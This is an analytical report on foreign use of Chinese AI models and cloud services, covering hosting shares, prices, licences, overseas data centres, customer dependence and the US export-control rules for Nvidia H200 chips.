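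Chinese hosts have a larger share when all Chinese models are counted together. On 27 November, according to Vantage, DeepSeek handled 16.7 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, Tencent 12.5 percent, and Baidu and MiniMax 1.7 percent each, or about a third in total. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, from around the same time, puts Chinese models at about two-thirds of the platform's traffic. If both figures are right, Chinese hosts handled roughly half the traffic for Chinese models, and somewhat more counting smaller Chinese hosts.

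Tencent's share probably reflects its own new model, Hy4 Flash, which had just risen to second place. A developer may be the main host of its model in the first weeks, either because other companies haven't set the model up yet or because the developer hasn't released the weights.

These shares can also change overnight. DeepSeek's service processed 3.3 trillion tokens on 4 November, 0.7 trillion the next day and 6.2 trillion on 27 November. OpenRouter sends each request to a host according to price, speed and availability, unless the developer chooses the host. Customers may not notice when the host changes, so a Chinese provider that wins traffic with a low price can lose it when another host charges less.

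Outside OpenRouter, the best evidence of use abroad comes from cloud companies' catalogues. Amazon and Databricks both offer Kimi K3, and Google offers V4.1-Flash. A bank that already buys computing power from Amazon can use a Chinese model under its existing contract. The catalogues show that American cloud companies expect some demand for these models, but not how many customers use them.

It is even harder to estimate how many companies run the models on their own servers, but the size of the files gives some idea of who can. The first version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash took up 160 gigabytes and V4-Pro 865, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs 20 chips just to hold the weights, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. V4-Flash needs three chips to leave any room for users' conversations. Few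 retailers would buy three servers for one assistant, so in practice most users of the largest open models need someone else to run them.

### Are Chinese hosts cheaper or faster?

The hosts of V4.1-Flash all start from the same weights, so a customer can compare them directly. The table gives the prices and speeds that OpenRouter listed on 23 November. The last column shows what the Indonesian retailer would pay each month for its 300 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, without any discount for repeated input.

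| Host | Home country | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Tokens per second | Retailer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | US | $0.14 | $0.42 | 88 | $63 |
| CoreWeave | US | $0.13 | $0.65 | 158 | $72 |
| StreamLake | China | $0.147 | $0.588 | 69 | $74 |
| Alibaba | China | $0.21 | $0.84 | 120 | $105 |
| Google | US | $0.30 | $1.20 | 77 | $150 |
| Together | US | $0.30 | $1.20 | 227 | $150 |
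| SiliconFlow | China | $0.30 | $1.20 | 48 | $150 |
| Baidu | China | $0.30 | $1.20 | 52 | $150 |

DeepSeek's own service would cost $75 off-peak, or $150 if every shopper wrote in at peak hours. Two small hosts, Morph and Relace, charged so little for input that the bill would have been about $27. Such offers may not last, because the lowest input price on the platform was $0.006 per million tokens that day and $0.051 on 1 December.

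These prices don't suggest that Chinese hosts are generally cheaper. StreamLake was cheap because of a 51 percent discount, and American companies matched or beat its price. Prices also change quickly. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, lists SiliconFlow at half the price shown for it in the table, which made it the second cheapest of the 14 hosts tested. Prices in that comparison varied by a factor of up to 5.1.

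Quality differs much less. OpenRouter lists seven results for V4.1-Flash on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, all between 89.1 and 91.0 percent. StreamLake scored 90.6 percent and DeepInfra 90.9 percent.

Three of the four Chinese hosts in the table were also slower than every American one. They could have too few chips or older ones, but a host with plenty of chips could also accept slower answers to lower its costs. A chip produces more tokens in total when it works on many users' requests at once, but each user waits longer.

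Kimi K3 gives stronger evidence of a shortage. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 11 hosts, of which only Moonshot, the developer, is Chinese:

| Host of Kimi K3 | Seconds until the answer begins | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 18.0 | 0.0% |
| Baseten | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 19.6 | 0.0% |
| Together | 28.0 | 0.0% |
| Nebius | 34.5 | 2.6% |
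| Moonshot | 47.9 | 8.8% |

Moonshot was the slowest of the 11 and failed most often. The gap was even larger when the testers set K3 to reason only briefly. At that setting, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, took 3.4 minutes for an average test task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives 15.2 minutes for Moonshot's own service.

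A lack of chips is a likely cause of Moonshot's slower service, since the company nearly ran out of servers after K3's release. It may also have moved its best machines to K3.1 Pro, the successor it began selling in October. In either case, more chips would probably make Moonshot's service faster and more reliable. But its rivals already offer K3 with shorter waits, so the extra chips might only bring Moonshot level with them.

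### Licences that charge the host

Together and Google can run V4.1-Flash without paying DeepSeek, because the model has an MIT licence. Moonshot's licence for its earlier K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Its K3 licence has a stricter clause, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates together have had revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

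The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so Amazon is far above it. The Indonesian retailer would not need an agreement to run K3 for its own shoppers, because it doesn't sell access to the model. It might need one if it resold the assistant to other shops.

A licence fee would let Moonshot earn money from foreign users without owning the chips that serve them. Foreign business would then depend somewhat less on chips, since a developer with good models but few chips could earn part of its income from fees paid by Amazon and Fireworks. A fee also makes it harder for hosts to undercut the developer. When K3 came out, seven hosts offered it on OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Fees to Moonshot could explain the identical prices, but so could the high cost of running a model with 2.8 trillion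 parameters.

The clause has not driven other hosts away, since 11 companies were offering K3 by October. Despite their competition, Moonshot's own API revenue tripled after K3's release, according to a report Sharma cites. Open weights can bring a developer customers, perhaps because people try the model elsewhere or read about it and then go to the developer's own service. It is unclear how many of Moonshot's new customers were outside China.

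### Models that only the developer can run

Withholding a model's weights, as Alibaba has done with Qwen4-Max, makes users much more dependent on the developer than a licence does. Alibaba then needs chips to serve each additional customer.

A delayed release temporarily has the same effect. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a price comparison by the billing software company Solvimon, still listed the weights as "announced" on 25 November. K3.1 Pro's list price was $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3's. Until the weights appeared, other hosts could offer only an older model.

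Customers who use a model through its developer's service also depend on how long the developer keeps offering it. Moonshot closed its K2 models to new users at the end of October and planned to retire them by the end of December, according to Solvimon. A company that had downloaded K2 could keep using it indefinitely.

Sharma thinks users depend on Chinese developers mainly for the next release. A user can keep the weights it already has, but only the developer can supply the newer ones it will need to keep up. She also reports that Beijing has considered export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Such controls would limit foreign users to older open models, unless Beijing still allowed them to use the newest ones as a service. If it did, Chinese developers would need much more computing capacity for foreign customers than they do now.

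American policy could have a similar effect. In September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. If Google, Together and DeepInfra dropped these models, their customers would have to move to hosts in other countries, run the weights themselves or choose another model. Some would probably switch to Chinese providers.

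### How much Chinese compute does this demand use?

Foreign demand for Chinese computing power looks much smaller than the token rankings imply, because most of the tokens are repeated input. On 27 November, DeepSeek's newest Flash model processed 6.14 trillion tokens for OpenRouter users on DeepSeek's own service. With Vantage's estimates for input and caching, the new work was:

6.14 trillion × 98.6% × 1.4% ≈ 85 billion new input tokens

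6.14 trillion × 1.4% ≈ 86 billion output tokens

The output is about half of what DeepSeek's whole system produced on one day in early 2025. At the speeds DeepSeek reported then, producing it in a day would take about 80 eight-chip servers, or some 650 chips. V4.1-Flash's smaller number of active parameters should reduce the number of chips needed, while long conversations and idle hours increase it. Even three times as many would be about 2,000 chips, a fifth of the number of H200s that several Chinese internet companies each received.

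DeepSeek's direct foreign customers could raise the number of chips it needs, but no public figure separates its foreign sales from its sales in China. If its total foreign traffic is ten times what it handles for OpenRouter, and its servers are busy half the time, it would need about 13,000 chips of the same kind, more than the number in one of those H200 deliveries. If the total is only twice its OpenRouter traffic, it would need about 2,600, and a chip shortage would be a weak explanation for any lack of foreign sales.

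Sharma expects the weights to bring business to the rest of the Chinese industry over time, and describes Qwen as a way to lead users to Alibaba Cloud. OpenRouter's data gives this only limited support. Where a developer has published the weights under a free licence, as DeepSeek has, most of the traffic has gone to other companies and much of the demand for chips to American clouds. Sharma concedes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes days, not years, so users are not yet tied to a Chinese supplier.

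OpenRouter's data doesn't include usage under private contracts, which matter most for Alibaba, whose customers often buy storage, databases and models together. A list of hosts that includes a Chinese company also doesn't show where that company's chips are. Alibaba could process a request in Singapore or Hangzhou, on American or Chinese chips. Measuring the demand properly would require each provider's token volumes by customer country, and the location and type of the chips that processed them.

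## What do Chinese cloud companies sell outside China?

Outside China, Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies mainly serve the international operations of Chinese firms, according to the Business Times' *China digital exports surge as Alibaba, Tencent lead global push*. A Chinese carmaker with a factory in Thailand, for example, needs to store and process data outside China, and may prefer the cloud it already uses at home. The providers have won foreign customers too, but they rarely disclose in their announcements how much those customers spend or whether they use AI models.

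### Data centres and planned investment

Cloud companies usually describe their reach by counting regions. A region is a group of data centres in one area, divided into availability zones with separate power supplies, so a failure in one zone doesn't stop the others. The totals below come from announcements by Huawei Cloud (2026), Alibaba Cloud (2026) and Tencent (2026), and include regions in China.

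| Provider | Regions | Availability zones | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Cloud | 34 | 101 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 31 | 107 | September 2026 |
| Tencent Cloud | 25 | 70 | October 2026 |

A cloud company's number of regions is a poor measure of its AI capacity, because a region can offer storage and ordinary computing with few or no AI chips. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, for example, offered fine-tuning in only one of the company's regions.

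Alibaba Cloud plans to open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands by September 2027. It will also add data centres in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. The company had announced a Dutch data centre in September 2025, so a region can take well over a year to open after it is announced. ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* reports a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, but that figure includes China.

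In 2025, Tencent Cloud planned to spend $650 million on data centres in Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, according to *Chinese Cloud Firms Ride AI Wave to Fast Track Global Expansion* (Chen and Li, 2025). A year later, Li Yutao, one of its vice-presidents, said it would double its spending on foreign infrastructure every year for three years (Sing Tao Headline, *騰訊雲擬每年翻倍海外基建投入*, 2026). Annual spending would then be eight times as high by the third year, but Li Yutao did not give the starting amount.

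ByteDance has a much larger project, a $38 billion data centre that its subsidiary TikTok is building in Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reports that ByteDance may add a second phase. TikTok could use the whole site for its own videos and recommendations, without selling any computing power to Brazilian companies. BytePlus, which sells cloud services abroad, is entering Saudi Arabia more cheaply. It will open its first Middle Eastern cloud region in data centres that the telecoms operator Mobily already has, according to Global Times' *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*.

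### How much do they earn abroad?

Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services was 60.97 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba's headline results don't show how much of this came from abroad.

Huawei Cloud earned 32.2 billion yuan from customers outside Huawei in 2025, 3.5 percent less than the year before, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia cited in China Internet Watch's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate*. Alibaba's cloud business has fewer regions but took in nearly five times as much, 158.1 billion yuan, in its 2026 fiscal year, although that total includes sales to other parts of Alibaba. Both companies' figures combine sales in China and abroad.

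Tencent publishes growth rates for its foreign cloud business but no amounts. Tencent (2025) announced that its overseas customers had doubled in number in a year, and in October 2026 it announced another doubling. If it counted customers the same way both times, it had about four times as many in 2026 as in 2024. But in the 2025 announcement, Tencent also said its international business had grown at "high double-digit" rates, which means less than 100 percent. If that refers to revenue, the average foreign customer was spending less than before, perhaps because many new customers were small or only trying the service.

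China's trade statistics don't show foreign cloud sales separately. The country's surplus in digital services more than doubled in 2025 to a record $33 billion, according to The Business Times, but that figure covers everything from telecoms to cloud computing. It also leaves out income that companies don't send back to China. If Alibaba Cloud's Singapore business earned money from an Indonesian customer and spent it on servers in Malaysia, the sale might not appear in the figures.

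The providers' market share outside China is hard to calculate without foreign revenue figures. Chen and Li wrote in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominated foreign markets. In China, the market-research firm IDC gave Alibaba 23 percent of AI cloud revenue in the first half of 2025 and ByteDance almost 13 percent, or about $390 million, according to Exame's *ByteDance, dona do TikTok, entra na disputa da nuvem com IA* (2026). That implies Alibaba earned about $700 million from AI cloud services in China over those six months, and its AI sales abroad were probably much smaller.

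### Services built around an open model

The simplest service a cloud company can sell around an open model is hosted access priced by the token. Tencent's TokenHub offers Tencent's Hy models and other developers' models through one API, with one bill.

Alibaba Cloud also sells to companies that want to become hosts. Its Smart Studio lets a business package models, set prices and bill customers under its own brand. An Indonesian telecoms company could use it to sell Qwen to local retailers, who might never deal with Alibaba.

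Alibaba Cloud claims that Smart Studio gets up to 505 percent more output from the same hardware than standard open-source software, or about six times as much. A gain that large probably requires an unusual task or a badly tuned comparison, because in LMSYS's 2025 test, open-source software on H100s came close to the speeds DeepSeek reported for its own system. If sixfold gains were typical, better software could make up for a severe shortage of chips.

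Providers rent chips to customers who want to train a model further. Huawei Cloud began offering clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to foreign customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says a cluster can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. This reliability matters much more to a company training a large model from scratch than to a retailer whose fine-tuning takes a few hours.

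Connecting the model to a company's data often takes more work than the training. For example, the Indonesian retailer's assistant has to look up the order as well as the delivery rules to say where a parcel is. Tencent's Agent Development Platform helps companies build agents that use their own data, and Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, connects to messaging apps and business systems.

Some customers don't want their data on a provider's machines. Tencent Cloud Enterprise installs Tencent's public cloud software on systems the customer controls, and Huawei has a similar product for governments and large companies. The customer keeps the data but still depends on the provider for updates.

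Providers also rely on local partners and training. In Brazil, Tencent works with Extreme Digital Solutions and Positivo to supply its PalmAI product to local businesses.

These services can earn money from models that another company developed. Huawei's coding tool, CodeArts, uses Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 alongside Huawei's own models.

### Who are the customers?

Alibaba Cloud's September 2026 announcement names several "global enterprises" that use its models. The table lists four of them, plus RayNeo, a smart-glasses maker that Chen and Li describe.

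| Customer | Based in | Model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Parcel | Indonesia | Qwen-VL-Plus | Reading finance documents |
| Loomi Entertainment Group | Malaysia | Wan and HappyHorse | Generating images and video |
| Panasonic Digital (Shanghai) | China | Qwen | Meeting minutes, contract review, inventory analysis |
| Unity China | China | Qwen and other developers' models | Writing and debugging game software |
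| RayNeo | China | A customised version of Alibaba's Tongyi model | Answering questions through smart glasses |

Only the first two are companies outside China. Panasonic and Unity are foreign brands, but the customers here are their Chinese businesses.

Lion Parcel, a delivery company, is similar to the Indonesian retailer in the example. Its finance staff used to copy information from order documents by hand. The company now extracts it with Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that can read images as well as text, and stores the results in a central archive. It uses the model through Model Studio and pays by the token. The announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning or name the chips or the data centre. Lion Parcel's head of IT says the system saves time and money, but gives no figures.

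The case is also limited evidence of demand for open models, because Lion Parcel may have chosen Alibaba Cloud for a model that other hosts couldn't offer. Alibaba generally sells its "Plus" models only as a service, although it publishes the weights of other Qwen models that read images.

Loomi has built two of Alibaba's visual models into Imaginary, its film-making software. Loomi does the tailoring in its own program, which controls what goes into the models and how their output is used. Alibaba Cloud and Loomi have also held two hackathons and trained more than 100 content creators. This lets Alibaba reach customers who might never have compared cloud companies.

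RayNeo, which is based in Shenzhen, is harder to classify because foreign users create some of the demand for the computing it pays for. Its customised model runs partly on its glasses and partly in the cloud, so when someone in Germany asks the glasses a question, RayNeo pays for any cloud computing used to answer it. In 2025 the company aimed to more than triple its foreign sales.

Alibaba may need chips near RayNeo's foreign users, just as it would for a German customer. But a Chinese company may already have a contract with Alibaba at home and engineers who know its tools, which would help Alibaba compete with American clouds. According to Caixin's *Chinese Companies Need a New Cloud Playbook for AI Abroad* (2026), Chinese firms going abroad need computing power, help with foreign regulations and local technical staff. A Chinese provider can win their business without persuading a foreign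 company to trust it.

It is hard to tell from Tencent's announcements how much of its foreign revenue comes from Chinese companies expanding abroad and how much from non-Chinese customers. Tencent says that nine out of ten Chinese internet companies that expand abroad use Tencent Cloud, but those companies could account for most of its foreign revenue or only a little.

Chen Jing, of a Chinese research society on strategy and technology, told Global Times that Chinese providers are moving beyond serving Chinese companies abroad and competing for local companies too. Tencent's customer list gives this some support, since it includes the Thai retailer CP Axtra, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the eastern European online shop eMAG.

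But some foreign customers buy cloud services that have little to do with AI. XLSMART, an Indonesian telecoms operator, moved more than 1,000 microservices to Tencent Cloud. Microservices are small programs that together run a larger system, and most don't need an AI chip. Tencent also sells video services to broadcasters, including two-thirds of the official broadcasters in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Sing Tao Headline. More H200 chips would do little to improve services such as football broadcasts.

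### Does a free model make users dependent?

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that Chinese companies give model weights away to sell the services around them, and that China gains influence when users come to depend on those services. She compares this with Huawei's rise in telecoms. Chinese state banks lent money to Huawei's customers on terms that competitors couldn't match, and countries that bought the equipment found it hard to replace.

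The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. In Ethiopia, ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, offered $1.5 billion in state credit in 2006 to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had become so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

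The weights of open AI models are free, but chips, data centres and software are expensive. Sharma gives the example of Egypt, where Huawei opened a cloud region and launched an Arabic language model with it. Huawei has also pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar programmes, but Huawei teaches people to use its own tools.

Sharma accepts that users can take an open model elsewhere, which they can't do with a mobile network, and she calls today's dependence "shallow". She thinks it will deepen if fine-tuned models, software and trained engineers build up around Chinese models faster than users can switch.

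How hard would it be for the Indonesian retailer to leave? Suppose it runs V4.1-Flash on Alibaba Cloud and adds one service after another.

A customer that only buys a model's answers by the token can easily leave its cloud provider. It has to send its requests to one of the model's many other hosts and check that the answers are still good.

A fine-tuned version is harder to move if the host won't let the retailer download the new weights. The retailer would then have to repeat the training elsewhere. Suppose it has 5,000 old conversations of 3,500 tokens each. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, or about 96 billion for a model with 16 billion active parameters:

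5,000 × 3,500 × 96 billion ≈ 1.7 billion billion operations

An H100 could do that in about half an hour at its theoretical top speed. At a tenth of that speed, with three passes through the conversations, the training would take about 14 chip-hours. That would cost less than $30 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips in 2025. The model would need several chips to fit in memory, and paying engineers to set up the job and test the result would cost far more than the computing. But a retailer that has kept its conversations could still afford to move.

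Connections to a customer's data are a greater obstacle to leaving Alibaba. Panasonic Digital's agents use Alibaba's DataWorks, MaxCompute and Hologres data products. To leave, it would have to copy its data to another provider and reconnect its agents to the databases there. A company with hundreds of such connections could need months, even if its model ran equally well elsewhere.

With a private installation, the retailer would already have its data on its own machines, but switching providers could still be difficult because its staff would know one provider's system, and it might need that provider to repair and update it. A government that has trained thousands of employees on Huawei's tools would have to retrain them if it switched.

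Customers' dependence on a cloud company therefore comes mostly from the data tools and business software around the model, which can tie a customer to a cloud whichever model it uses. The model itself adds little unless its weights are closed. Tencent, for example, lets customers choose other developers' models in TokenHub and WorkBuddy. A customer could replace Tencent's Hy4 with another model and still find it just as hard to leave Tencent.

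American clouds sell the same kinds of services, which weakens Sharma's argument. A bank that runs DeepSeek's model on Amazon and connects it to Amazon's databases becomes dependent on Amazon. Free weights help Chinese clouds in the way she describes only when users run them on a Chinese cloud. Sharma herself notes that African governments' AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants.

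Companies also change clouds more often than the comparison with telecoms suggests. Tencent says eMAG and the payments company iyzico have both moved work to its cloud. Li says many new customers came to Tencent because other foreign clouds were unreliable. These are a seller's success stories. Still, if XLSMART could move more than 1,000 programs to Tencent, it could probably move them to another cloud, though that would cost money.

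Sharma's argument is strongest for governments that buy the model, data centre and training from one company. They would have to replace all three at once, and a poor country might have few other offers. The argument is much weaker for a retailer that buys tokens.

### Help from Beijing and obstacles abroad

Beijing has promised to help Chinese companies export services, including AI, according to The Business Times. Under its Global AI Governance Action Plan, it also offers developing countries help building AI skills and systems. A new world AI cooperation organisation is based in Shanghai. Zhipu pitches "sovereign AI agents" directly to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

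Sharma expects state money to play a role in AI similar to its role in telecoms. There is less evidence for this than there is for Huawei's network equipment. Alibaba, for example, launched a $10 billion share sale in August 2026 to pay for computing infrastructure and data centres. Selling shares doesn't rule out state support, but it differs from lending foreign governments the money to buy Chinese equipment.

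Company executives told Wu Yangyu that they wanted more support in legal disputes abroad and faster approval for moving data across borders, rather than subsidies (*China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*). China's approval process is slow even for anonymised data, so Beijing hinders the companies' expansion as well as helping it.

In Europe, Chinese cloud companies must comply with data protection law and the EU's AI Act, which can lengthen preparation and raise costs. Regulators in parts of Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa often require a local partner or local data storage. BytePlus gets both in Saudi Arabia through its agreement with Mobily. The executives said that regulators had blocked few projects outright, but each additional country required new legal work and often a different technical design.

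Such rules can also bring customers to a provider with local data centres, such as Alibaba Cloud's in Frankfurt.

Li told reporters that Tencent addresses some customers' concerns about data by separating services that store or analyse customers' data from services that don't involve core user data, such as video conversion and network acceleration. A foreign company can then buy the second kind with less legal risk. This doesn't work for the retailer's assistant, because the model has to process what shoppers write.

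The executives also told Wu Yangyu that their biggest problems abroad had little to do with computing power. If that is true of most Chinese providers, more American chips would increase their foreign sales less than the American executives fear. But chips seem to matter more to Alibaba. In *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*, Fong reports that the company's chief executive acknowledged that the remote-access rule, besides disrupting its data centre plans, will create uncertainty for its products and services in 2027. The two accounts may describe different businesses. A company that sells a model to a few foreign customers can need more lawyers long before it needs more chips, while Alibaba is trying to fill data centres on several continents.

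## Which American AI chips may Chinese companies buy, and where may they install them?

If Alibaba wants Nvidia H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, BIS will consider the application case by case, but it will normally refuse the same chips for Alibaba's data centre in Singapore. The difference comes from a 2023 rule that BIS kept when it reopened sales to China in January 2026.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

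In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips going anywhere in China, but a Chinese company could still order the same chips for a data centre in another country. BIS extended the licence requirement to those orders in October 2023 with the headquarters test, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Since then, a controlled chip has needed a licence, wherever it is going, if the company receiving it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Alibaba Cloud can't avoid the test by setting up a Singaporean company, because that company's ultimate parent would still be in China.

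Exporters had reason to doubt in 2025 whether the test still applied. The Biden administration had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the test had been in force since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) says that data centres that had received chips without a required licence could keep using them until further notice.

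Policy on sales to China itself changed even more often. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. It earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant licences for them. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

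The H200, which Trump offered to approved Chinese customers that December, is a much better chip than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It requires a chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second.

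The rule requires a chip to meet both limits, although McGuire's summary presents them as alternatives. This matters for inference because a chip with a low TPP and very fast memory could be excellent at answering customers' requests but would fail the second limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

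The rule also caps the total TPP of each product shipped to China and Macau at half the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's American launch. Chips of the same model have the same TPP, so in practice the cap is half the number of chips shipped to those US customers. A product with no American sales has a cap of zero, so Nvidia couldn't use this route for another chip made only for China, like the H20.

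CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s outside China, 85 percent of them to American customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000 chips

McGuire's figure of about 1 million is higher because he assumes that all 2 million went to American customers. CNAS expects the cap to rise very little, since American buyers have switched to newer chips. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the Washington think tank IAPS, forecasts that the cap will grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off.

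An exporter such as Nvidia must also certify several things about the sale:

- It will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer will not give remote access to military users or to parties on certain US blacklists.
- The buyer has procedures for screening its customers and has described how it will physically protect the chips.
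- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before export. It may test a sample instead of every chip.

Because of the testing requirement, Nvidia has to bring H200s from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to the United States before sending them to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country. CNAS thinks this route may be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip for 900,000 chips. Nvidia can't ship directly from Taiwan instead, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

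BIS reviews applications that meet every condition case by case and may still refuse them. CNAS notes that the government could also change the policy at any time or approve exports above the cap.

### One chip for Hangzhou and one for Singapore

Suppose Alibaba orders two identical H200s. Nvidia applies for a licence to send the first to Hangzhou, supplies the certifications, has the laboratory test the shipment and pays the tariff. BIS reviews such applications case by case, and the US government has approved Alibaba as a buyer.

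The second chip is for Singapore. Even if it came from the same batch as the first and passed the same test, the new policy would not cover it, because that policy applies only to users located in China or Macau. The chip still needs a licence under the headquarters test, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. This is weaker than a ban because BIS can make an exception, but Alibaba can hardly plan a data centre on the assumption that it will.

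| What Alibaba wants to do with an H200 | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| Import it from the United States to Hangzhou | Case by case |
| Import it directly from Taiwan to Hangzhou | Presumption of denial |
| Import it from the United States to its Singapore data centre | Presumption of denial |
| Move it from Hong Kong to its Singapore data centre | Presumption of denial |

Because of the restriction in the last row, Alibaba can't simply send its share of the H200s stored in Hong Kong to Singapore. It might be able to use them in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Using them there would depend on the licence's terms and on Beijing, but it would give Alibaba American chips outside the mainland's import controls.

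The January rule allows the Hangzhou chip to be used to answer the Indonesian retailer's shoppers. The rule bars remote access for military and blacklisted users, and the retailer is neither. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote users that are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or have a parent company there. The list would have to include a Chinese carmaker renting the chips for its Thai factory, but not the Indonesian retailer. An individual licence could add stricter conditions.

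The rule is stricter if the retailer wants its own version of a model. A buyer that rents out computing power must agree not to transfer weights trained on the chips to any user that the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba could run V4.1-Flash in Hangzhou and send answers to Jakarta, because the answers contain no weights. If it fine-tuned the model on its H200s and let the retailer download the result, it would be transferring such weights.

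Read literally, the same condition could affect open-weight releases. If Alibaba trained its next Qwen model on licensed H200s and published the weights, anyone could download them, including users not named on any licence. The rule doesn't mention open releases, so it is unclear whether BIS would treat them as transfers. If it did, Alibaba could train its open models on other chips, or keep the weights private and sell the model only as a service, as it does with Qwen4-Max.

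### How many chips arrived?

The January rule had almost no effect on supply in the first months of 2026 because Beijing blocked the purchases. CNAS reports that Chinese customs told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and that officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. According to Brookings, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May.

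Brookings thinks Beijing refused partly because Washington had already cut off the supply of the H20, and could do the same with the H200 after Chinese companies had built their models around it. Beijing also wants its own chip industry to have customers. Brookings compares this to how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years while its own card network, UnionPay, caught up. Merchants had to accept worse service in the meantime, just as Chinese AI companies now have to manage with fewer or weaker chips.

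Beijing relaxed its position somewhat in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

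The US government would let the chip in Hangzhou serve the Indonesian retailer, but the Chinese government would prefer that companies use it to train models. If companies follow that guidance, H200s will help foreign sales mainly by improving the models and freeing older chips to run them.

The first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten such licences would cover up to a million chips, more than CNAS's estimate of the cap. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong.

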